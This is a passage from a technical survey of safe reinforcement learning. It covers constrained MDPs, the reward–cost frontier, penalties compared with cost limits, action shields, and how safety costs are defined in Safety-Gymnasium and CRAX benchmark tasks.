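Without a margin, the final policy was safe on average, but about a third of the intermediate policies were not. The adaptive margin eliminated these violations and lowered the final return by only about 1 percent, compared with 9 percent for the largest fixed margin. The count of zero violations is probably too low. The researchers mention that the first policy under the adaptive margin earned more on average than the best safe policy, which is possible only if it exceeded the limit in some grids.

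### The reward–cost frontier

Solving the programme for a range of cost limits gives the reward–cost frontier, the highest return attainable at each limit. For the four routes, the frontier consists of straight lines joining three of them: NOISY (cost 0, return 14), LEDGE (cost 0.05, return 15.9) and HAZARD (cost 1, return 17). DETOUR lies below the frontier because its return is 4 points lower than NOISY's at the same cost.

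| Cost limit d | Best policy | Return | Reward loss | Value of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | NOISY | 14 | 17.6% | 38 or more |
| 0.025 | NOISY 50%, LEDGE 50% | 14.95 | 12.1% | 38 |
| 0.05 | LEDGE | 15.9 | 6.5% | 1.16 to 38 |
| 0.5 | LEDGE 53%, HAZARD 47% | 16.4 | 3.4% | 1.16 |
| 1 | HAZARD | 17 | 0 | 0 to 1.16 |

The frontier is concave, which means that each equal increase in the limit adds no more return than the one before. This is true of every CMDP, because an agent can mix two policies. Suppose one policy is best at a limit of 0.2 and another at 0.4. An agent that tosses a coin at the start of each episode to choose between them has an expected cost of at most 0.3 and a return halfway between theirs. The best return at 0.3 can't be lower than that, so the frontier never falls below the straight line between two of its points. Lindner and colleagues rely on a closely related fact,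 that any mixture of safe policies is also safe when safety means a limit on expected cost.

The best policy may have to randomise. Each corner of the frontier is a deterministic policy, and a grid has only finitely many of those. If the limit falls between two corners, the agent must mix them to use the whole budget. At d = 0.5, a designer who insists on a deterministic policy has to use LEDGE and loses half a point.

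With a single cost limit, the agent needs to randomise in at most one cell of the grid. A linear programme always has an optimal solution in which the number of unknowns above zero is at most the number of constraints. An 8-by-8 grid has 65 constraints, one for each state and one for the cost. Each state the agent visits needs at least one unknown above zero, which leaves at most one for a second action.

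### λ as a price

The slope of the frontier is the Lagrange multiplier λ, the return gained per unit of extra cost allowed, which economists call a shadow price. Between NOISY and LEDGE, the return rises by 1.9 points for 0.05 units of cost, so λ is 38. Between LEDGE and HAZARD, it rises by 1.1 points for 0.95 units, so λ is about 1.16. Raising the limit from 0 to 0.01 therefore adds 0.38 points, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.51 adds about 0.01. Each value of λ applies only up to the next corner of the frontier, so raising the limit from 0 to 0.1 adds just under 2 points rather than the 3.8 points we would get if λ stayed at 38.

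The same number comes out of the Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a term of the objective:

L(π, λ) = E[R] + λ(d − E[C])

For any λ of zero or more, the maximum of L over all policies is at least as high as the best return within the limit, because the second term is never negative for a policy that meets the limit. At d = 0.5, the maximum is 17 for λ = 0 and 18.15 for λ = 5. It is lowest at λ = 1.16, where it equals the linear programme's optimal return of 16.4. Standard software for solving the programme also outputs this λ. Neural-network methods can't solve the programme, so they adjust λ during training instead.

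### Why a fixed penalty can miss the budget

Even a well-chosen fixed penalty may not do the same job as a limit on cost, although the Lagrangian looks like a reward with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. Among the four routes, with a penalty of p, HAZARD scores 17 − p, LEDGE scores 15.9 − 0.05p, and NOISY scores 14. HAZARD is the best route for any penalty below 1.16, LEDGE for any between 1.16 and 38, and NOISY for any above 38. Penalties of 2 and 30 therefore both lead to LEDGE, which uses only 0.05 of a budget of 0.5.

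At exactly 1.16, HAZARD, LEDGE and every mixture of the two have the same score. The best policy for d = 0.5 is among them, but it scores no higher than always taking HAZARD, which has twice the permitted cost. Lindner and colleagues prove that if a CMDP requires randomisation, any reward function that makes the right policy optimal also makes some unsafe policy optimal, because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy.

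The right penalty also depends on the task. If the agent carried goods that made every reward 40 times larger, LEDGE would be the best route for penalties between about 46 and 1520. No single penalty per unit of cost would make LEDGE the best route in both tasks, but a cost limit of 0.05 would. Lindner and colleagues prove that even a penalty that varies freely by state and action can't always work for two tasks.

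They also tested this on 100 random grids, each with 20 goals and 10 restricted cells. Several algorithms that inferred one shared penalty from the behaviour of safe agents all produced unsafe policies, including one that was given those agents' true rewards. The researchers' method, which inferred constraints, stayed safe. In a driving simulator, the inferred penalties led to substantially more violations on a new task, which the researchers attributed to the penalty being the wrong size. Some of these failures may come from having to learn the penalty rather than from using one.

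### The case for stating a limit

Ray and colleagues object to penalties mainly because nobody knows the right one in advance. This objection disappears in a small grid with known probabilities, because the frontier shows the cost that results from every penalty. But a designer who can compute the frontier has already solved the constrained problem and doesn't need the penalty. The objection matters most in continuous tasks, where nobody can compute the frontier.

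They also argue that more safety usually stops being useful beyond some point, and that a limit marks this point while a fixed trade-off does not. Suppose the designer considers one slip in 20 trips acceptable. With a limit of d = 0.05, the agent takes LEDGE and keeps the extra 1.9 points. With a penalty of 50, it gives up those points to eliminate a risk the designer considers acceptable.

Their remaining objection is that a penalty that produces a safe policy by the end of training doesn't address safety during training. A limit doesn't automatically address it either, as the agent without a safety margin showed in Ma and colleagues' grid worlds.

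### The case for a large penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues defend using penalties to minimize the probability of entering an unsafe state, regardless of the task reward, which is a different aim. Once the penalty is large enough to do this, its exact size doesn't matter. In the four-route example, any penalty above 38 makes the agent choose NOISY, as does a limit of zero.

When slips make a risk limit of zero impossible to meet, a designer has to find the lowest achievable risk before setting the limit. A large penalty leads to the safest available policy without that step.

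They propose a formula for a sufficient penalty, which applies to undiscounted tasks in which unsafe states end the episode:

(R_min − R_max) × D / K

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step, and D is the longest expected episode length from any state under any policy that eventually ends the episode. K, which the researchers call controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is unrelated to the variance of the TD error. The penalty is larger when episodes can be long, because the agent could lose many points by avoiding the hazard. It is also larger when slips leave the agent little influence over the outcome.

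The formula fails when two policies are equally safe, as NOISY and DETOUR are, because K, the smallest difference in safety between any two policies, is then zero and the penalty becomes infinite. The definition of K makes sense only if it leaves out such pairs. A penalty smaller than the formula gives can also be enough, although the researchers state that any smaller penalty leads to an unsafe policy. An agent whose goal is closer than the hazard and gives more reward needs no penalty at all, and in the researchers' own four-state environment, a smaller penalty was sometimes enough.

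In practice, the agent estimates the penalty while it learns by subtracting its highest value estimate so far from its lowest. If its estimates have ranged from −2 to 0.9, entering an unsafe state gives a reward of −2.9 instead of the usual reward. If slips keep taking the agent into the hazard, the estimates for nearby cells fall and the penalty grows.

The researchers tested this in a small grid with a wall, a lava cell next to the start, and a slip probability of 0.25. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step. They first tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5 points. With small penalties the agent often ended in the lava, while large ones kept the failure rate low but slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When the researchers varied the slip probability from 0 to 0.5, the agent learned larger penalties in the more slippery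 grids. Its failure rate still rose, because an agent that starts beside lava can't always avoid slipping into it.

The slower learning matters for the dispute because it gives designers a reason not to simply pick an enormous penalty. The lava results are consistent with Ray and colleagues' warning that too severe a penalty interferes with learning, though here it only delayed learning.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tried a simulated robot task in which any collision ended the episode. Their agent collided much less often than agents trained by two constrained algorithms with a cost limit of zero, but earned less reward. The constrained agents did not meet their limit, so this comparison shows a weakness of those two algorithms rather than that a penalty is a better way to state the aim.

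They also argue that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward, and that their method does not need one. But someone still has to tell the agent which states are unsafe, and a list of unsafe states is a cost function with values of 0 and 1.

The researchers acknowledge that the method applies only to hazards that end the episode and treats them all as equally bad, which makes the agent very cautious. To distinguish a broken vase from an injured child, they suggest giving lesser harms a fraction of the full penalty. A designer would then have to choose the fractions and would face the same difficulty as before, because changing a penalty may leave the policy unchanged or may switch the agent from one corner of the frontier to the next.

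## Blocking unsafe actions in advance

An agent that trains under a cost limit or a penalty usually has to enter hazards before it learns to avoid them. A shield prevents this by checking every action before the agent takes it, starting with the first step of training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves what a system can and cannot do.

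### A shield for a small grid

Take again the grid of three rows and five columns, with the start at the left end of the middle row, the goal at the right end and the hazard halfway between them. Suppose the cell between the start and the hazard is now ice, so an agent that steps onto it slides into the hazard whatever it does next. A designer can build a shield in four steps:

1. List every cell except the hazard, which leaves 14.
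2. Remove each cell where no action is certain to keep the agent on the list, and repeat until nothing more drops out. Here only the ice goes, leaving 13 cells.
3. In those cells, block every action that could take the agent off the list. There are six: moving right from the start, moving left from the cell beyond the hazard, and the four moves from the top and bottom rows into the ice or the hazard.
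4. Train the agent with an ordinary algorithm on the remaining actions.

The agent learns the six-step detour, which earns 44 points instead of 46, and never enters the hazard, even when it explores at random.

A filter that looked only one step ahead would let the agent onto the ice, because stepping onto it does no harm in itself. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that must brake long before it reaches a cliff. They find the safe set by solving a game against an environment that always produces the worst possible outcome.

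### When moves can slip

This worst-case rule breaks down in a grid where any move may take the agent to any neighbouring cell. The designer has to remove every cell next to the hazard, then the neighbours of those cells, and so on until none are left. A probabilistic shield avoids this by tolerating a small risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

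risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from the next state s′. Suppose an action has a 5 percent chance of taking the agent into the hazard and otherwise leads to a cell where v is 0.02. Its risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 0.07, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 blocks it and one with a threshold of 0.1 permits it. If every action in a state exceeds the threshold, the shield permits only the least risky ones.

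Like a cost limit on single steps, the threshold doesn't limit the risk of the whole episode, because v is calculated as if the agent will behave as safely as possible from the next step on. If the agent could turn off onto safe ground after each step, a threshold of 0.05 permits ten steps in a row with a 5 percent risk each, or a 40 percent chance of a fall in total.

The shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions, so the learning algorithm must be able to restrict its choice to that list. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. The replacement may be a fixed action such as braking, or the permitted action with the highest estimated value.

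### What the designer must know

A shield needs a rule that defines a violation, a model of how actions lead to one, and a way to match the agent's observations to the model's states. It doesn't need the rewards, and the model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the contents of a delivery robot's parcels. But Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to be conservative, meaning it must allow for everything the real environment can do. Pranger and Könighofer's software writes such models for a set of small grid worlds. For other environments, the user has to write the model, which the two researchers acknowledge can take considerable effort.

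In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) replaced the model with a danger detector that learns from accidents in a practice grid. The agent spent 4000 episodes in a 10-by-10 grid with a moving obstacle, and the detector learned to recognise states that led to a collision within two steps. The agent then trained on three new 15-by-15 grids. Whenever the detector flagged danger, a hand-written policy took over and either waited or moved out of the obstacle's path.

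On one grid, the share of episodes that ended in a collision fell from 28.7 to 6.2 percent with Q-learning and from 17 to 1.1 percent with Sarsa. The agents also earned more reward during training, because each collision took away a point and ended the episode. The detector was about 92 percent accurate, so it couldn't guarantee safety. The method also moves many of the accidents to the practice grid, where the agent trained for twice as many episodes as on each new task. This helps only if accidents there are harmless and the obstacle behaves the same way in both places.

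### Exploring when the hazards are unknown

When the locations of hazards are unknown, the agent can explore outwards from a small safe area, as it did on the Martian terrain. It enters a new cell only when that cell would be safe even if the agent's estimate were off by the full margin of error.

Suppose the safety cost of a cell must not exceed 0.5, and the cost changes by at most 0.2 between neighbouring cells. The agent measures 0.2 in its starting cell. The second cell's cost is therefore at most 0.4, so the agent may enter it, but the third cell's cost could be as high as 0.6. If the agent measures 0.25 in the second cell, the upper bound for the third drops to 0.45 and the safe area grows. If it measures 0.35, the bound is 0.55 and the agent has to stay out of the third cell, even if the true cost there is only 0.3.

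*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) judged actions before the agent tried them, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and an error margin. The margin is narrower near places the agent has already measured. SNO-MDP, the algorithm behind the Mars terrain experiment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, uses the same kind of model. Besides the safe starting area, it needs a limit on how sharply safety can change and full knowledge of where each action leads. It maps the safe area first, so it no longer has to account for uncertainty about safety when it starts looking for reward.

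MASE, the emergency-stop method that Wachi and colleagues proposed in 2023, doesn't require known transitions. At each step t, it permits an action only if

μ(s, a) + Γ(s, a) ≤ b_t

where μ is the estimated safety cost, Γ is the error margin and b_t is the current limit. If no action passes, the agent makes an emergency stop and receives a penalty for the action that led there. The penalty is a constant divided by the smallest margin among the available actions. With a constant of 1, it is 2 points when that margin is 0.5 and 20 points when it is 0.05. The agent therefore loses little for an early stop that may have been unnecessary, and much more once the model is confident that no safe action was left.

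### The 20-by-20 grid experiments

Wachi and colleagues compared MASE with SNO-MDP on 100 random 20-by-20 grids. With a fixed safety limit, both methods earned the same reward and had no violations. When the limit changed over time, SNO-MDP violated it in 87 of the 100 runs, while MASE had no violations and earned 2.4 times as much reward on average.

SNO-MDP assumes a fixed limit, so a cell it has certified as safe can become unsafe when the limit tightens. MASE checks each action against the current limit and can stop when it has no safe action left. The 87 violations occurred when SNO-MDP's assumption didn't hold, so the fixed-limit result is the fairer comparison.

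An agent with no emergency stop can pass the check at every step and still reach a state with no safe action. In *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024) point out that even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, receives only a safe or unsafe label for each action, and it must, with high probability, keep every action safe until the end of the episode.

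The algorithm relies on a known conservative policy that changes the situation only slowly, such as driving at a low constant speed. It estimates how safe an action is, then subtracts the most that safety could deteriorate over the remaining steps if the agent switched to the conservative policy. This deduction is proportional to the number of steps left. The algorithm permits the action only if the result is still above the safety threshold. It also requires that similar states and actions have similar safety.

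The researchers tested LoBiSaRL on 100 random 20-by-20 grids, in 50-step episodes where moves went in the intended direction 80 percent of the time. The table gives reward relative to an agent that ignored safety.

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Moves at random | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Uses a linear model of safety | 0.73 | 18.3 |
| Checks only the next step | 0.86 | 3.3 |
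| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0 |

Checking only the next step reduced reward by 14 percent and still allowed a few unsafe actions. LoBiSaRL eliminated those but reduced reward by another 10 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that it is often too conservative, because it allows for the worst drift at every remaining step, and a typical episode contains much less.

### Shielding whole options

The later work on city maps by Ascari and colleagues, published in November 2026, looks further ahead without a model of the environment. Its shield judges whole options, each of which takes the agent to the next intersection. A set of rules gives the probability p that a single move is safe, based on sensors for the four adjacent cells. A critic then learns the probability S that the entire option is safe:

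S(s, o) = E[p(s, a)(β + (1 − β)S(s′, o))]

Here β is the probability that option o ends in the next state s′. If an option takes ten steps that are each 99 percent safe, S is about 0.90 at the start.

The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by that option's S and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the agent is equally likely to choose an option with S = 0.99 and one with S = 0.1. The shield lowers the probability of the dangerous option from 50 to 9 percent. If the agent would otherwise choose the dangerous option 99 percent of the time, it still does so 91 percent of the time. The shield therefore makes risky options less likely but doesn't block them unless S is zero.

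The larger map has 43 by 43 cells, a forbidden military zone and, in half the episodes, pedestrians on the shortest route. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal, and a violation ends the episode. Ascari and colleagues trained each method ten times for 500,000 steps and counted violations during training. When the critic learned alongside the policy, the shield reduced violations by 87 percent compared with an agent that used the same options without any safety method, and by 83 percent compared with one that adjusted a Lagrange multiplier to meet a cost limit. All three agents solved the task. With a critic trained beforehand, violations were close to zero.

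A shield that checked only single moves also led to few violations on this map, but its agent never learned to reach the goal. On a smaller map, where the agent had a 30 percent chance of repeating its previous move at each step, agents with either shield reached the goal. The option shield with the online critic had 75 percent fewer violations there than the single-move shield, because an agent that can't stop reliably has to turn away earlier.

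The 83 percent figure depends on how the researchers tuned the rival method. Among the settings that solved the large map, they chose the one with the fewest violations, 773 in the tuning runs. Another setting had only 206, but its agent never reached the goal. The experiment also assumes correct rules, perfect sensors and hand-written options. And since a violation ends the episode before the agent can earn anything, it gains nothing from unsafe short cuts. The results therefore can't show how much reward an agent would lose with option shielding in tasks where such short cuts increase reward.

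### A separate emergency controller

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, also published in November, divide each decision between two controllers. The regular controller picks a direction to keep the average task cost low, while the emergency controller picks a mode, Shield or Normal. The emergency controller maximises

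ρ = lim (1/n) log P(the agent stays safe for n steps)

as n grows, assuming the worst choices by the regular controller. If every step has a 1 percent risk, ρ is log 0.99, or about −0.01. The best possible value is zero, which the controller reaches if it can keep the agent safe indefinitely. The two controllers learn together, but the emergency controller learns faster, so the regular one adapts to safety behaviour that has nearly settled.

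In a 5-by-5 grid with three hazards between the start and the goal, the agent moves in its chosen direction 70 percent of the time in Normal mode and 60 percent in Shield mode. In Shield mode, the agent stays where it is if a move would end in a hazard. The researchers also tested a fixed version of CarGoal, a task from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark in which a simulated car drives to a goal past hazards. They reduced it to 169 safe states and one unsafe state. Across 100 training runs in each environment, the finished policies had a violation probability of exactly zero and a high probability of reaching the goal within 60 decisions. Two other methods reached the goal less often and had high violation probabilities.

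The zero applies only to tests without exploration. During training, the agent picks its mode at random in a tenth of its decisions, so it can still enter a hazard. The environment also makes the result easier to achieve, because Shield mode prevents every violation and the algorithm only has to learn when to use it. A reliable safety mechanism like this has to be built separately. The convergence proof also assumes that the agent can get from any safe state to any other, which isn't true in CarGoal.

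### Where the reward goes

Wachi and colleagues tested MASE on two Safety Gym navigation tasks. It stayed within the safety limit in every episode but earned less reward after training than methods that violated the limit. They attribute the loss to error margins that were sometimes too wide. MASE made an emergency stop in 154 of 500 episodes on PointGoal and 397 on CarGoal, including 46 of the last 100 on CarGoal. Each stop ended the episode, so the agent could not collect more reward.

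An agent also loses reward if the best route lies beyond an area it can't prove safe. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of safe policies rather than safe cells, and the best policy may be outside that set. An agent that only pursues reward may never collect the data needed to expand the set, so the algorithm first tries the safe policies whose results are most uncertain. But exploration can't help if a hazard completely surrounds a rewarding area.

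Shields can slow learning because they limit what the agent tries. Adding a safety filter to an ordinary algorithm can make its exploration arbitrarily bad, according to As and colleagues. Safety mechanisms may also slow the agent itself. In Lin and colleagues' grid, Shield mode needs about a sixth more attempts than Normal mode for each successful move in the intended direction. The emergency controller may keep the agent in Shield mode even far from the hazards, where both modes are equally safe, because it ignores task cost.

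In some environments, a shield raises reward instead. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a frozen lake where the agent gets 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into a hole, with a 5 percent chance of slipping on each move. Over five training runs, agents with a shield learned to finish the task, while those without one stayed in the safe area near the start. Standing still scores 0, which is better than falling in, so an agent that falls often enough may learn to stay put before it finds the goal.

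### Signs of an over-strict shield

*It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) sets two standards for a shield that lists permitted actions. The list must include every safe action and no unsafe ones. An over-strict shield permits only safe actions but leaves some of them out. In the most serious case, it blocks every path to the goal, and no learning algorithm can solve the task. A designer can check for this before training by searching for a path to the goal that uses only permitted actions.

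During training, frequent emergency stops may mean that the shield is too strict if they continue after the agent has had time to learn, as they did with MASE on CarGoal. Staying near the start may be another sign, although an agent without a shield can do the same, as on the frozen lake. The designer can test this in simulation by raising the threshold slightly. If the return rises and violations don't, the old threshold was stricter than necessary.

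A shield that learns from experience can remain too strict indefinitely, because the agent never tries the actions the shield blocks. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield with new data, so it has to address exploration beyond the permitted actions, which puts safety at risk.

### Signs of a wrong model

If a shield is supposed to guarantee complete safety, a single violation proves that the model, the rules or the sensors are wrong. With a probabilistic shield, the designer has to compare how often violations follow permitted actions with the rate the model predicts. A movement that is impossible under the model is an earlier warning, and may come before any harm.

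*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shields based on the single most likely estimate of each transition probability often achieve high reward but can be unsafe, so high reward is not evidence that the estimates are right. Suppose a move slips 5 percent of the time. An agent that tries it ten times has a 60 percent chance of never slipping. The most likely estimate of the slip probability is then zero, and the shield would permit the move right beside a hazard. To rule out a 5 percent slip probability with 95 percent confidence, the agent needs 59 tries without a slip, preferably somewhere a slip does no harm.

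A wrong model can also reduce reward without making the agent safe. In the LoBiSaRL experiment, the agent with a linear model of safety earned less than LoBiSaRL and took 18.3 unsafe actions on average, while LoBiSaRL took none. The true relationship wasn't linear, so the agent avoided some safe actions and allowed many unsafe ones.

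## Writing safety costs into continuous-control tasks

In a grid world, an agent is either in a hazard cell or outside it. A simulated robot can also clip the edge of a hazard, brush against an obstacle or run slightly too fast, so the designer has to decide what cost to assign to each degree of unsafe behaviour.

### The Goal task

In Safety Gym's Goal task, a robot drives to a goal, and each time it arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere, until the episode ends after 1000 steps. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended the benchmark in *Safety-Gymnasium*, partly because nobody still maintained the software that connected it to the MuJoCo simulator.

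The simplest robot, Point, moves on a flat plane and has two controls, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk as well as to find the goal.

The robot senses its own motion and uses simulated lidar to measure how close the objects around it are, but it has no map. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the robot gets 16 lidar readings each for the goal, hazards and vases, with a range of 3 units. Each reading covers a 22.5-degree sector. Each lidar detects only one kind of object, as Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page explains, so the robot never has to work out whether an object is dangerous.

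Level 1 has eight hazards and one vase, placed at random in a square with sides of 3 units. The hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through. The vase is in the way, but hitting it has no cost at this level. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases in a larger square, and hitting a vase there does have a cost.

The reward at each step is

r = β(D_last − D_now)

where D is the distance to the goal before and after the step and β sets the scale. The robot also gets a bonus for reaching the goal. The distance rewards for a whole trip add up to β times the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever path the robot takes. A detour around a hazard therefore loses only time. If a direct trip takes 40 steps and a safe one takes 50, the robot reaches 20 goals per episode instead of 25 and gives up a fifth of its return.

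In Safety Gym's benchmark tasks, the cost is 1 for every step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. According to the documentation of ALF, a software library that includes these tasks, the total is still 1 if several violations happen at once. A robot that enters a hazard while knocking over a vase therefore gets the same cost as one that only enters the hazard.

The Safety-Gymnasium documentation instead gives a graded cost for hazards, proportional to the hazard's radius minus the robot's distance from its centre. For a radius of 0.2 and a scale of 1, the cost is at most 0.2 per step, so a limit of 25 would allow at least 125 steps inside hazards rather than 25. Anyone comparing published results should check whether the software converts the graded cost to 0 or 1 before adding it up.

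### What a limit of 25 allows

Ray and colleagues used a cost limit of d = 25 for every constrained agent they trained. Ji and colleagues kept this limit, as did *CRAX*. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, the limit allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1000-step episode, or 2.5 percent.

The 25 steps may be 25 separate touches or a single long crossing. Suppose a hazard is 0.4 units wide and the robot moves 0.01 units per step. Driving across the middle takes 40 steps, which exceeds the limit, but at twice the speed it takes 20 steps and stays within it. A cost per step therefore encourages the robot to cross hazards quickly, which is sensible if the hazard is a hot surface but dangerous if it is a crowd.

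The same cost limit is stricter in longer episodes. Episodes in *CRAX* last between 200 and 2000 steps, and all of them have a cost limit of 25. If each unsafe step costs 1, the robot may be unsafe for 12.5 percent of the steps in the shortest episodes but only 1.25 percent in the longest. The duration of a step also varies between robots. The Point robot acts every 0.008 seconds, so 25 steps last 0.2 seconds, but the same number of steps lasts 1.25 seconds for the six-legged Spider.

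Discounting changes the meaning of a cost limit even more. Ray and colleagues apply the limit to the undiscounted sum of costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is unsafe at every step has a discounted total of 100, so a limit of 25 on that total would allow it to be unsafe a quarter of the time.

None of these figures comes from an analysis of harm. Safety Gym's environments emit costs but don't include a limit, because Ray and colleagues consider that the human designer's decision. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) reject positive limits where any violation would be a catastrophe, much as Chen and colleagues do for collisions. They add that using such limits confuses the safety requirement with a setting of the training algorithm. Whether the objection applies to the Goal task depends on what its hazards represent, which the task doesn't specify. The limit of 25 is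 best understood as a convention for comparing algorithms.

### How the formulas treat small and large violations

*CRAX* has eight tasks and uses several forms of cost. In the table, c is a weight that the designer chooses for each task.

| Task | Cost per step | What the agent can do cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and Push, solid obstacles | c for each obstacle touched | Hit an obstacle hard, if the contact is brief |
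| Goal and Push, round hazards | c × (1 − distance/radius) inside the hazard | Cut across the edge |
| Circle | c while outside the boundary | Go far outside instead of just outside |
| Velocity | c while above the speed limit | Go far over the limit instead of slightly over |
| Height | c × (height − maximum)/δ above the maximum | Stay slightly too tall for a long time |
| Pathway | c × (1 − distance/radius)² for the deepest foot in each hazard | Graze hazards, or put a second foot in the same one |
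| Lift | c for each restricted foot on the floor | Stamp briefly instead of resting a foot lightly |

In the Height formula, δ sets how quickly the cost rises with height. Circle's higher levels also have a cost for hazards inside the boundary, and Pathway has a separate cost for falling.

The cost rules differ most in how they treat grazes. Suppose a robot's foot enters a hazard by a tenth of the radius and every weight is 1. The cost for that step is 1 under a 0-or-1 rule, 0.1 under the linear formula and 0.01 under the squared one. A limit of 25 then allows 25, 250 or 2500 such steps. A Pathway episode has only 2000 steps, so under the squared formula a robot could graze a hazard at every step and still count as safe. This may be right for a puddle that gets deeper towards the middle, but not for an electrified plate, where any contact is dangerous.

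A 0-or-1 speed cost is the same however far a robot exceeds the limit. The humanoid's limit is 1.41 metres per second at Level 1, so running at 1.51 incurs the same cost as running at 2.41. If the robot earns reward for speed, the best use of its 25 unsafe steps is to sprint. *CRAX* also offers a hinge cost, which is zero up to the limit and then rises in proportion to the excess. With a weight of 1, this cost is still 1 at 2.41 metres per second but only 0.1 at 1.51, so the robot can run at 1.51 for ten times as many steps as under the 0-or-1 cost.

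The weight given to a cost can matter as much as its form. In Circle, the agent earns reward for orbiting a point at a set radius, and the boundary cuts across that orbit. A picture of an unconstrained agent at Level 3 shows it circling outside the boundary for the whole episode, and such agents had an average cost of 99. Each episode has 1000 steps, so a step outside apparently adds at most about 0.1 to the cost. A cost limit of 25 would therefore let an agent spend at least a quarter of the episode outside.

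Costs that are either 0 or 1 have the advantage that people can interpret them. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* recommends using only these costs because they make the constraint easier to specify. A designer who wants a robot to break a rule in at most 1 percent of steps can set that limit directly, whereas a limit of 25 on squared penetration depth doesn't translate into a rate like this. The advantage of graded costs is that they change as the agent gets closer to compliance. If a humanoid is much too tall for a ceiling, a graded cost falls with every centimetre it crouches, while a 0-or-1 cost wouldn't change until the humanoid was under the ceiling.

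Some costs depend on the robot's own body. Ji and colleagues include a pair of robot hands that throw and catch a ball. One finger joint can move 20 degrees either way, and each step in which it goes beyond 10 degrees has a cost of 1.

### Hazards in the way

How often the short route is unsafe depends on both the number of hazards and the area they are spread over. In Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task, Level 1 has eight hazards in 9 square units and Level 2 has ten in 16, so the hazards are sparser at Level 2. But Level 2 also has ten vases that carry a cost, so the density of all objects with a cost rises from 0.9 to 1.25 per square unit.

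Whether an object is solid also matters. A robot can take an unsafe short cut through a hazard circle, but a pillar stops it, so even an agent trained on reward alone has a reason to go around the pillar. The Goal task in *CRAX* has 12 hazards at Level 1, all of which the robot can drive through. Level 2 has eight of those and eight solid obstacles. The average cost of an unconstrained PPO agent was 100 at Level 1 and 97 at Level 2, even though Level 2 has more objects. It rose to 193 at Level 3, which has 12 hazards the robot can drive through and eight solid obstacles.

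### Speed limits

For walking robots, the designer can set the difficulty almost directly by choosing a speed limit. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* sets each robot's limit at half the maximum speed that PPO reached after a million training steps. When the reward is mostly for forward speed, a robot that keeps to the limit should lose roughly half of it. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, one constrained method lost 45 percent of the reward on these tasks. A bonus for staying upright reduces the percentage lost because the robot collects it at any speed.

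*CRAX* describes its speed limits as 100, 75 and 50 percent of an unconstrained agent's speed, but its Level 1 limits match Safety-Gymnasium's to two decimal places for all five robots. Safety-Gymnasium's limits are half of PPO's maximum speed, so Level 3 allows only a quarter of it. This helps explain why even Level 1 is so restrictive, with the unconstrained humanoid averaging a cost of 1153.

Such speed limits depend on how well the reference agent was trained. Between two versions of Safety-Gymnasium, the humanoid's limit fell by 40 percent and the one-legged Hopper's doubled. Results from the two versions aren't comparable, even though the tasks have almost the same names.

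An agent that far exceeds the cost limit may have to give up little reward to comply. Ji and colleagues report that unconstrained PPO incurred 1.9 times the permitted cost with the Point robot in the Goal task and 38 times with the humanoid in the speed task. The humanoid was therefore over the speed limit at about 960 of 1000 steps. But a robot that always ran 1 percent too fast would incur 40 times the permitted cost, and it could comply by slowing down 1 percent.

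### Falls and negative rewards

Episodes usually end when a robot falls, which stops both reward and cost from accumulating. With a cost of 0 or 1 per step, a humanoid that falls on the 20th step can't exceed a limit of 25, however recklessly it moved. A low total cost should therefore be read together with the length of the episode. Pathway's separate cost for falling partly corrects for this.

Many walking tasks also subtract a penalty for effort, and its size can change which outcomes the robot learns to avoid. In the Height task, the humanoid gets 1 point per step plus its forward speed, minus 0.01 times the sum of its squared control signals. With 17 controls between −1 and 1, the penalty is at most 0.17, so a humanoid that moves forwards always has a positive reward. In the Lift task the factor is 0.5, and a Spider that uses all 12 controls at full strength loses 6 points per step.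 If that is more than it gets for moving and staying upright, it can raise its return by falling over early, as in the four-state environment of Nangue Tasse and colleagues.

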